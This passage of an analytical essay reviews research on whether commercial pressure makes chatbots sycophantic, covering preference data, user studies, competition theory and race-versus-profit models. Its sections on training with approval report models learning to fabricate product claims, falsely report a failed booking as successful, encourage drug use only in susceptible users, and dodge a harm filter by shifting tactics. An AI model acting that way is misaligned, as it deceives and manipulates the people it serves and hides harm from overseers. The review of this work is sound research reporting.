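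The newest evidence weakens it further. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded answers in three collections of human preferences and checked whether each user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, the former name of LM Arena, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected judgments in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user had a point. (The researchers did this work at Meta, which has trained models on its users' reactions and so has some interest in the answer.)

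The averages hide a strong preference for agreeable answers in one dataset. When users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena (also known as LM Arena), 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Altman wanted to top the LM Arena leaderboard in December 2025, and a company that trains to win there may be learning from voters who like to be told they were right.

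Shapira and colleagues suggest a reason to expect this. People who rate answers to their own question may hold the mistaken belief it contains, and will then see the answer that agrees with them as correct. An independent rater is less likely to have the same misconception. If that is right, thumbs-up ratings are worse training data than ratings from paid strangers, because the person pressing the button nearly always wrote the question. But this is a conjecture, and the three collections differ in too many other ways to show whether it is correct.

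### Moloch's Bargain

Agreement is only one way to win approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when models compete for an audience. They set up three contests:

- In sales, a model read the description of an electronics product on Amazon and wrote a pitch for it.
- In elections, it read a real congressional candidate's biography and wrote a short campaign speech.
- On social media, it read a news article and wrote a post meant to get the most likes.

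The instructions in all three required the model to stay faithful to its source. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article, and 20 simulated audience members gave their thoughts and picked a favorite. GPT-4o-mini played all the audience members from short character sketches, some of which came from films, such as a shopper who was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. The simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also trains it to predict what the audience members thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for misbehavior. These are the results for text feedback:

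| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** wins against the untrained model | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| **Elections:** wins against the untrained model | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Adds figures that aren't in the source | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Uses populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| **Social media:** wins against the untrained model | 57.5% | 52.4% |
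| Adds figures that aren't in the source | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encourages unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Misbehavior increased in nine of the ten comparisons. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. The training kept the messages that won, including some that won with claims that weren't in the source, although nobody had asked for or rewarded fabrication. A company tracking only its sales would have seen an improvement.

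This is the most useful result here for the argument about profit, because it shows that a commercial objective can change how a model behaves without anyone choosing to make it deceptive. But the same training would have the same effect at a company that wanted leaderboard votes and didn't care about sales.

The widely quoted figures are easy to misread, though. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the engagement pair comes from a single trained model. The sales pair combines results from two training methods, and the election pair combines results from two models. The percentages are also relative to very low starting rates. Llama's 14% increase in misrepresentation is about three extra pitches out of 1,024, and Qwen's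 188.6% increase in disinformation is about 32 extra posts.

"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what El and Zou measured. GPT-4o flagged any number that wasn't in the source, so a figure would count even if it was true. One flagged post gave a death toll of 80 when the article reported at least 78. People who checked a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o's labels, but it missed four of the ten cases they judged to encourage unsafe acts.

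The results also depend on the choice of audience. When El and Zou replaced the character sketches with basic demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populism still increased, but invented figures in campaign speeches didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts decreased slightly. El and Zou also didn't train a comparison model on randomly chosen messages, so some of the changes may come from retraining a small model on its own writing.

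They did test one result on people. Thirty-eight participants compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training, and chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This closely matches the simulated result and suggests that the extra persuasiveness was real, but not that the false claims caused it. Real shoppers, unlike simulated ones, could also return the watch case and leave a bad review.

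### Singling out susceptible users

El and Zou's models wrote one message for everybody, but a chatbot talks to one person at a time and often knows something about them, which makes another kind of manipulation possible. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took a safety-trained Llama-3-8B and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in four situations where they expected trouble.

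In one case, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to the chatbot about a problem such as drug use as if it were a therapist and rewarded it for supporting what they wanted to do, so the model learned to encourage them. This took only a few rounds of training, even though the original model had almost always behaved well.

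Real users wouldn't all reward bad advice, so the researchers made most users in the therapy conversations sensible. Susceptible users were described as seeming gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. Encouraging everyone to take drugs would now get mostly bad ratings, and discouraging everyone would lose the susceptible users' approval, so a model had to tell the two groups apart to get the highest reward. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users and to give the rest appropriate advice. It could still do so when the susceptible users weren't explicitly described as gullible.

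This kind of behavior is hard to detect from averages. If 2% of users are susceptible and a model gives harmful advice to all of them and nobody else, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will find about two bad ones. A standard benchmark may find none, because its questions lack the cues that trigger the behavior. When Williams and colleagues ran tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original.

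They tried two remedies, and neither was reliable:

- **Adding safety examples.** This did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it did improve the model's benchmark scores, so a developer could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.
- **Filtering out bad conversations.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it judged harmful before the model could learn from them. This often helped. In the booking task, though, the model stopped lying about the ticket and learned to talk people out of traveling, which the filter was worse at recognizing.

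The researchers also let a trained model reason in private before it answered. Its reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes included a plan to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model actually reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence of anything like intent. But it suggests that developers can't count on finding an open admission of manipulation in a model's private reasoning.

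Larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, also learned harmful behavior. The study's main weakness is that another language model simulated the users, with preferences the researchers specified. The researchers admit that one of their four situations is unrealistic, but argue, plausibly, that the method needs only a small minority of real people to reward bad advice. They also note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things happened on Chai and Replika, which are among the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. These cases suggest a link, but a few cases can't show that the training caused the behavior.

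### Approval from real users

There is less evidence from deployed products, and it is less dramatic. The best comes from Meta. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta's researchers trained three versions of its assistant that differed only in how much weight their training gave to "love" reactions. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on "love" reactions | Change in "love" reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
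|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. When hearts were weighted most heavily, it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who were still talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The model was exploiting a proxy, as the theory predicts, but the result was closer to the opposite of a companion app that won't let people leave. Training on approval and training on engagement can teach a model different behaviors, and it isn't obvious in advance which odd habit a signal will produce.

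The researchers noticed a more cheerful tone but nothing like the manipulation in Williams and colleagues' simulations. However, they weren't testing for manipulation and could have missed a change that affected only a few users. Meta was also rewarding helpfulness and safety, as real developers generally do, while the simulations had no comparable restraint beyond the two remedies. The simulations therefore show what a model can learn from approval when little else restrains it, but they don't show how often that happens in released products.

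There is better evidence that real approval is a flawed guide. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for answers that could distort someone's view of reality or that made value-laden decisions for them. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't reliably discourage the potentially harmful ones either. People choose which conversations to rate, so the ratings may not represent everyone, and some users may want to hand over a decision. Still, a developer who trained on those ratings alone would reward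 some of the most worrying answers.

Current models also adjust their answers to who is asking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message containing a doubtful claim, with or without a paragraph about the person who had supposedly written it. The paragraph increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. A paragraph about somebody else made little difference. Nobody had trained these models to exploit a particular group, so this differs from the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. But products with memory give a model the kind of information about users that targeting requires.

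### What a developer can do about it

The most direct remedy is to subtract points when a model agrees with a false claim, much as OpenAI did when it scored GPT-5 for sycophancy during training. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was before. If agreeing answers all score 0.25 points too high, as in the business-plan example, the penalty is 0.25. They haven't tested this exact penalty in training, and it depends on a reliable way to detect unwarranted agreement. If the detector misses some kinds of agreement, the model may learn to use those, much as one model learned to talk people out of their trips.

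Another option is to have an AI judge rate the answers in place of people. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this, but a judge can have the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning agreement. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on 20 sets of instructions like these agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favored the opposite values. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

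Developers can also collect preferences from a wider range of people, or check that their data doesn't reward agreement when users need correcting. The simplest remedy is to give approval less weight, but this reduces the gain in approval. Meta's researchers thought a weight of 0.1 struck a better balance than 0.3, though the version with 0.1 gained only about a third as many extra hearts.

Some developers have evidently done much better than others. When given no description of the user, the 14 models agreed inappropriately between 0.2% and 48% of the time, with some of the Claude models close to zero. The test used invented users, so these aren't the rates real people encounter. But developers commonly train models like these on human preferences, and the low scores suggest that this training doesn't have to produce a model that gives in to the user.

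## Do users choose flattering AI, and does it harm them?

A company that wants money or growth has a reason to make its AI flattering only if users reward flattery. Users could do this by rating the AI highly, choosing it over something else, or coming back and paying. OpenAI's employees said that users returned more often to HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI hasn't published the figures. Outside researchers have mostly had to rely on ratings and choices, and their results seem to conflict.

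### Advice about a quarrel

Some of the best-known evidence that people like flattery comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The top-voted comment on every post said the poster was in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

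The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Each person was randomly given either a version told to treat their actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, or one told to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Afterward, those who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and gave 13% higher ratings for how likely they were to use it again.

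In a similar experiment, 804 people read a real dispute from the Reddit forum, imagined they had posted it, and read a single AI reply. The effects on judgment were larger, and the difference in how likely people were to use the AI again was still 13%. A friendlier, chattier style didn't change how people judged the dispute, so the AI's verdict seems to have mattered more than its tone.

The main weakness is that the comparison chatbot was instructed to find fault with the user whatever they described. Without a neutral chatbot or a group that thought the conflict over without AI, the experiment can't show whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them more contrite. People would naturally rather return to a chatbot that takes their side than to one that condemns them, and 13% seems a small difference given that contrast. More worryingly, people described the flattering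 chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so many evidently didn't notice the flattery.

### Thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026, they recruited about 1,500 Americans, who each made ten decisions from a set of 30. Some decisions had a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, while others were matters of preference, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

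For each decision, participants read the task and said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and in half the conversations it had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their initial leaning. Most decisions affected how much money participants received.

To measure flattery, the researchers listed 201 arguments that might come up and had Claude mark which ones the chatbot raised. Even without the extra instruction, the chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning.

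One would expect this to push people further in the direction they already favored. To check, Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average decision of people who leaned up (toward sending a lot, say) with that of people who leaned down. Without a chatbot, the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot lowered the first group's decisions by 0.113 and raised the second group's by 0.103, so the gap changed by

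−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

or about a fifth of its original size. The estimate pointed the same way in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only task where the chatbot came close to significantly widening the gap was pricing two bags of coffee. Few experts saw this coming. Of 249 researchers who answered a survey, 82% predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

The likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot tells people things they hadn't considered. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The extra instruction undid most of the effect on decisions, and the gap between the two groups was about the same as with no chatbot. The chatbot with this instruction was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument. It also made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary chatbot did and seemed to reduce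 their errors by less, although the difference in errors wasn't always statistically significant.

After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted to use it again for a later task. The researchers acted on that choice for a few participants.

| | Effect of extra flattery | Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1–5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
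| Enjoyment (1–5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share who wanted the same chatbot again | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

The effects of extra flattery are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant, but they are all evidence against people wanting more of it. People cared more about getting the newer model. At least for decisions like these, a company would probably win more users by improving its model than by making it more flattering.

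Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model favored the user's leaning, but this tendency did not increase significantly after 2024. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much validation as users like.

This result is only partly reassuring, because if companies have settled on the amount of flattery users like best, they are doing what the capital-accumulation account predicts. The experiment also didn't include a chatbot less flattering than the ordinary one, so it doesn't show whether people would accept one.

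### Three weeks of sympathy

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made that missing comparison in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They ran five experiments with 3,075 people, who mostly discussed personal dilemmas with versions of GPT-4o. One version affirmed whatever the user thought. For the neutral version, a second AI step removed validating language from the answers. Some experiments also included a version that challenged the user.

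In one experiment, 500 people had three exchanges with each version, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The flattering version won 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

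In the longest experiment, which followed 1,364 people for three weeks, those with a chatbot were supposed to have 12 conversations with it. People who had the flattering version rated their satisfaction with their real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. They didn't spend less time with other people, but they became almost as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to friends and family. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with the flattering version made people expect it would take slightly more effort to be understood by someone they normally confide in.

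All of these effects are small. For the three-week experiment, the researchers also picked topics in which someone was considering or had done something unwise, where flattery was most likely to do harm. Still, many people talk to a chatbot for much longer than three weeks, and nobody knows whether the effects would fade or grow.

The appeal of the flattering AI didn't wear off over the three weeks, and people's sense that it understood them grew. OpenAI had blamed its sycophantic update partly on too much attention to short-term feedback, which suggests that the appeal of flattery fades. However, people with the neutral or challenging versions were no more likely to drop out than people with the flattering one. This is a weak test of retention because Ibrahim and colleagues paid a bonus for finishing, but none of the other experiments tests it better.

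### Why the results differ

The three groups of researchers asked somewhat different questions about what people want:

| | Subject | What they compared with the flattering AI | Test of demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A conflict from the user's life | An AI that found fault with the user | Stated likelihood of using it again | 13% higher for the flattering AI |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly economic decisions | An ordinary, mildly flattering AI | Whether to keep the same chatbot | 1.5 points lower for the flattering AI |
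| Ibrahim and colleagues | A personal situation | Neutral and challenging AIs | A choice among all three | 54.6% chose the flattering AI |

The appeal of flattery may level off, which would reconcile these results. A company would then lose some users by making an agreeable chatbot neutral or hostile, but gain none by making it even more agreeable. If so, the profit motive explains why companies tolerate some sycophancy, but it doesn't predict that their models will keep getting more sycophantic. HH doesn't fit this theory well because users preferred it to a version that was already sycophantic, although they may have preferred it for other reasons.

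Whether users want flattery probably depends on the subject too. Flattery gets in the way when someone wants the right number for a tax bill, but someone who has just fallen out with their sister may mainly want to feel understood. Conlon and Schwardmann found much the same effect on moral decisions as on others, but the moral decisions involved sending a stranger part of $3, which isn't much like a family quarrel. They accept that flattery could do more harm in more personal matters. Nobody has yet run the same test of demand for flattery on both practical and personal subjects.

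None of the experiments covered several months in which people could leave and come back, as customers can. AI companies have such data on their own users but mostly keep it private. The experiments therefore give the commercial explanation some support when people want sympathy, but very little when they want an answer they can check.

### Heavy use and loneliness

Short experiments also can't show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of heavier use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's interest began with ChatGPT's humanlike voice mode. Some outside testers had told it "I'll miss you" when they finished.

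Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automatic classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations. They also received 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 of them from "power users" who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. Power users were slightly more likely than other respondents to consider ChatGPT a friend, but most people in both groups didn't. Among about 6,000 power users the researchers studied more closely, most rarely or never showed any given sign of emotional use. Only about the top tenth showed these signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

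These data can't establish causation. OpenAI knew little about its users' lives, so someone who grew more affectionate toward ChatGPT might have been responding to the model or to a life event such as a divorce. The survey respondents were also self-selected.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the second project, a randomized trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they chose.

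The trial's most widely quoted finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less with other people, and reported more emotional dependence on the chatbot and more compulsive use. The researchers accounted for how lonely people were at the start, so the explanation isn't simply that lonely people used it more. But they didn't randomly assign how long people talked, so something else could have affected both use and loneliness. For example, a breakup halfway through the month could make someone both lonelier and keener to talk.

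The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less, but either change could have come from the holidays or the season. More than 60% of the people recruited didn't finish, so those who did may not have been typical.

People randomly assigned to the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 5.6 minutes for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. For a given amount of use, both voice groups were less lonely and less dependent than the text group, although the advantage shrank with heavier use. Comparing groups at equal use is imperfect, because the voice itself affected how long people talked. Still, the most engaging design increased use without obviously harming the average person. The trial didn't vary flattery, so it didn't test whether sycophancy makes people lonely.

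OpenAI's safety researchers took from this work the idea of suggesting breaks during very long sessions. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe harm to some users. The criticism of the study was partly fair, but a break reminder is so easy to add that OpenAI hardly needed proof that long sessions cause harm. The company may have delayed because it was reluctant to reduce use, or just because the product team had other priorities.

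### Small shares of a very large number

The worst harm may fall on people too rare to affect an average. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so those rates come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. At the 1.2 billion users that OpenAI reported in November 2026, the same rates would give 840,000 and 1.8 million, though they may well have changed because OpenAI has since replaced the models.

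The estimates include people who would have been ill anyway and don't separate them from people whom ChatGPT made worse, so they aren't counts of people it harmed. Something this rare is also hard to count. Suppose 300 people in a million have symptoms, and an automatic detector finds 270 of them but wrongly flags one in every 2,000 of the others. It would flag about 770 people, or 0.077%, and nearly two-thirds of them would be false alarms. The true figure could therefore be lower than OpenAI's estimate, or higher if its methods miss many cases.

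Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 and found that about 0.076% had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for this or a related harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of all use.

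In these conversations, Claude most often went wrong by validating something the user already believed. It rarely invented false information. Users usually asked for this validation, then built on it. Some became convinced of elaborate conspiracies and ended relationships or sent angry messages as a result.

Users no longer tended to approve of such conversations once they noticed the harm. Their ratings were well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, which most of them continued to hold. User approval can therefore correct mistakes that people recognize while rewarding those they miss.

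Making a model safer doesn't always make it less popular. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize dangers that become clear only over time. It found that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them, so a company has little commercial reason to leave out such a protection. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer inadequate answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. It lists long conversations, which heavy users are most likely to have, among the areas that still needed work.

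### Can competition protect users?

If people often can't tell when a chatbot is flattering them, competition between companies might still protect them. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* proves that it can, under certain conditions. The first concerns what the companies want. Some weighted average of their interests has to come close to the user's own interests, even if no single company shares them. Formally, for every action a and every possible state of the world y,

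|w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + … + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u is how good the outcome is for the user, U₁ and U₂ are how good it is for each company, the weights w can't be negative, c is any constant, and ε is a small error.

The paper gives the example of drug companies that each offer doctors a medical AI. Suppose there are two, and each wants patients to get well but also gains 4 points if the doctor prescribes its own drug:

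| | Benefit to the patient | Value to company A | Value to company B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 6 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Drug B | 8 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

Company A would rather sell the worse drug. But the average of the two companies' payoffs is always the patient's benefit plus 2, so their biases cancel out. If a doctor can compare the two AIs and use the better one, a company that gives bad advice will lose out.

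Flattery is a harder case because the companies' biases may all point the same way. If every company wants users to benefit but also gains when a flattered user comes back, every weighted average of their interests includes some of that extra gain. Adding more companies of the same kind doesn't remove it. This worry seems realistic because all 54 of Conlon and Schwardmann's models favored the user's side, although a model's behavior is only a rough guide to what its developer wants. A company that makes money differently, such as by charging a flat fee, could help, but it would still want users to renew.

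In the paper's tests on survey data, a weighted combination of several models' opinions matched people's answers better than any single model did. This supports the condition for opinions, where models differ from people in different directions, but it doesn't show whether companies' commercial interests cancel out.

The second condition is that users can judge which model will serve them best. In one version of the theory, people make mistakes but still choose better actions more often than worse ones. The mistakes in that version are random, but someone who trusts whichever chatbot agrees with them makes the same mistake every time.

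People seem to meet this condition fairly well when they can check the results. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred the newer model, and they tended to ask for AI help on tasks where they later found it useful. People seem to meet the condition much less well with personal advice, where they called a flattering chatbot objective and approved of conversations that had misled them. Some people may want sympathy more than advice, though, and under the theory a flattering chatbot would be a good result for them.

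Companies also have to keep the behavior that users evaluated. Someone who carefully chose ChatGPT in early April 2025 was using the HH version a few weeks later.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users who want different things. If companies can tailor their models to each person, competition can still serve everyone well under a similar condition. If each company has to offer everyone the same model, the market can settle into a state where users get almost no useful information. A company may withhold facts that would help most people because those facts would lead a few to do something it dislikes.

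All 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately more often once they had a description of the user. But this theory, in which personalization protects users, does not account for someone who mistakes that agreement for good advice.

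## Could a race for capability explain the same conduct?

Chai, Meta and xAI all worked to keep people talking to AI characters, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT on the answers users liked. That looks like putting growth first, but a company that cared only about reaching some capability before its rivals might have done much the same, because it would still need money and training data. The companies may also have done some of this by mistake, or simply because users wanted it.

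### Products that pay for research

The funding explanation is the strongest of these, since any product that makes money can help pay for the next model. Sam Altman gave this explanation in October 2025, when OpenAI was launching the video generator Sora 2 and an app to compete with TikTok. Critics had brought up his talk of AI that could help treat cancer. According to Mezha's *Sam Altman explained OpenAI's need for investment*, he replied on X that OpenAI mostly needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that almost all of its research effort was going into artificial general intelligence. In Mezha's summary, commercial products were a way to show progress and attract resources for that research.

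Altman had an obvious reason to describe a video app this way, but he has told a similar story about OpenAI's early years. In Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*, he recalled that after GPT-3, OpenAI had something interesting but no idea what to do with it, and needed much more money to build GPT-4. By his account, models that cost a billion dollars are hard to pay for "as a pure science experiment", so the team started looking for a business that could fund the research it was already doing.

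A laboratory may well have started selling products to pay for research, but that doesn't settle what drives it now. As it sells products, it acquires investors and long contracts, which then limit what it can do. For example, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the amount due within 12 months at $69.8 billion. Anthropic now has to sell a great deal of AI, whatever its founders want. A lab that began with no interest in profit would end up under much the same pressure.

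OpenAI is under even more pressure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites reports that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company expected. (Annualized revenue is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year.) OpenAI also expected to spend $45 billion more cash in 2026 than it took in, and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, though one source said it still had $130 billion.

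The funding explanation can be used to excuse almost anything. If every profitable feature counts as part of the race, no feature could be evidence against a race. To make the explanation testable, we have to ask whether a product adds more capability than it uses up.

### When a racer would build an engaging product

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives each team a score of c − s, its capability minus its level of safety. Here is an invented extension, meant only as an illustration. Suppose engagement work earns revenue that buys r units of capability, but takes staff and compute that would otherwise have produced k units. A team that does the work has a score of

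c − s + r − k

A pure racer does the work only if r is greater than k, while a profit-seeker does it whenever the work earns more than it costs and more than the same resources would earn in another product.

Say a companion feature uses $10 million of compute and earns $12 million, and no other product would do better with that compute. Let one unit be the capability that $1 million of research compute normally buys, so k = 10. If the lab can spend its $12 million on more compute at the usual price, r = 12 and even a pure racer builds the feature. If a shortage makes replacement compute 50% more expensive, the $12 million buys only 8 units. The racer then drops the feature and uses the compute for research, while the profit-seeker keeps it. (This assumes that the lab can't rent its compute to someone else at the higher price.)

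The two explanations therefore predict different conduct where engagement makes money but doesn't advance capability. They predict the same conduct when compute is easy to buy and the company reinvests everything. Fast-growing companies tend to reinvest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about Anthropic's stock-market filing, noted that shareholders should expect no dividends (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

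Anthropic's spending on compute in 2026 doesn't show whether it was racing or seeking profit, although the scarcity of compute should have made the difference visible. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) describes a shortage of processing power at all the frontier companies, for both research and commercial work. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost it significantly more than its long-term ones. Rijo reports that this was a main reason Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. A company would pay that premium to avoid falling behind in a race or to serve waiting customers.

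One difficulty is that r includes money from investors, who may be impressed by user numbers long before those users pay for anything. In 2025, ChatGPT didn't yet carry ads, so a free user who came back every day cost OpenAI money. OpenAI could still gain if the user later subscribed, if it was planning to sell ads, or if a larger audience helped it raise capital. A racer and a profit-seeker would both value these gains.

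Meta is a better case for telling the two explanations apart. It spent more than a year tuning its AI characters for engagement, and its advertising business was so large that it hardly needed revenue from them to pay for research. Unless the work taught Meta something useful for its frontier models, r was probably small and k was not zero. The comparison is imperfect because the people who tuned the characters might not have worked on frontier models otherwise. Still, wanting more use is a simpler explanation for this project than wanting to win a race.

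### What developers learn from use

An engaging product could also help a company racing for capability by producing training data. More users provide more examples of what people ask for and how they react, and a rival without those users would find such data hard to get. If the data improved a model enough, the company might sensibly run a popular product at a loss.

Whether user data makes a model more capable depends on what the users are doing. When a programmer asks an AI to fix a bug and the corrected program passes its tests, the model's developer learns that it solved a real problem. If a lonely person replies to an AI companion, the reply shows that the last message kept the conversation going. Data of this kind can help a developer prolong conversations, but it is hard to see how it would make a model better at physics.

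OpenAI's experience supports this distinction, because training on users' choices did more for GPT-4o's popularity than for its science and reasoning. Such training may still have some wider benefit, since models that understand requests better are more useful at everything. However, the data explanation fits coding tools and office assistants much better than it fits companion apps.

Sora is an exception because video may teach a model how objects move. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* treats a rival's store of video and records of how people engaged with it as an advantage that OpenAI had to make up for through deals with Shutterstock and Disney. People making and watching clips in the app could have supplied some of this data. When OpenAI closed the app, it said the research team would keep working on simulating the world to advance robotics. So the research probably mattered to OpenAI, but the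 data from the app apparently wasn't worth the compute needed to run it.

### Mistakes that go one way

Another explanation is that companies made mistakes and corrected them. This fits HH, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, fairly well, since OpenAI withdrew it within days. If the company had wanted flattery above all else, it could have kept the model available until people stopped joking about it.

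But A/B testing affects which mistakes reach users. If half of a developer's accidental changes increase use and half reduce it, the test catches the ones that reduce use and lets the others through, so the mistakes that reach users all increase use.

We should therefore expect honest people who measure use to make errors that tend to increase it. We can't infer their motive from the choice to measure use, because a lab that needed funding would have had as much reason to count return visits as a business that wanted profit.

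Error is also a poor explanation for planned conduct, such as Chai's training of chatbots for longer sessions or Musk's reported push for more "user active seconds" at xAI.

### Giving people what they want

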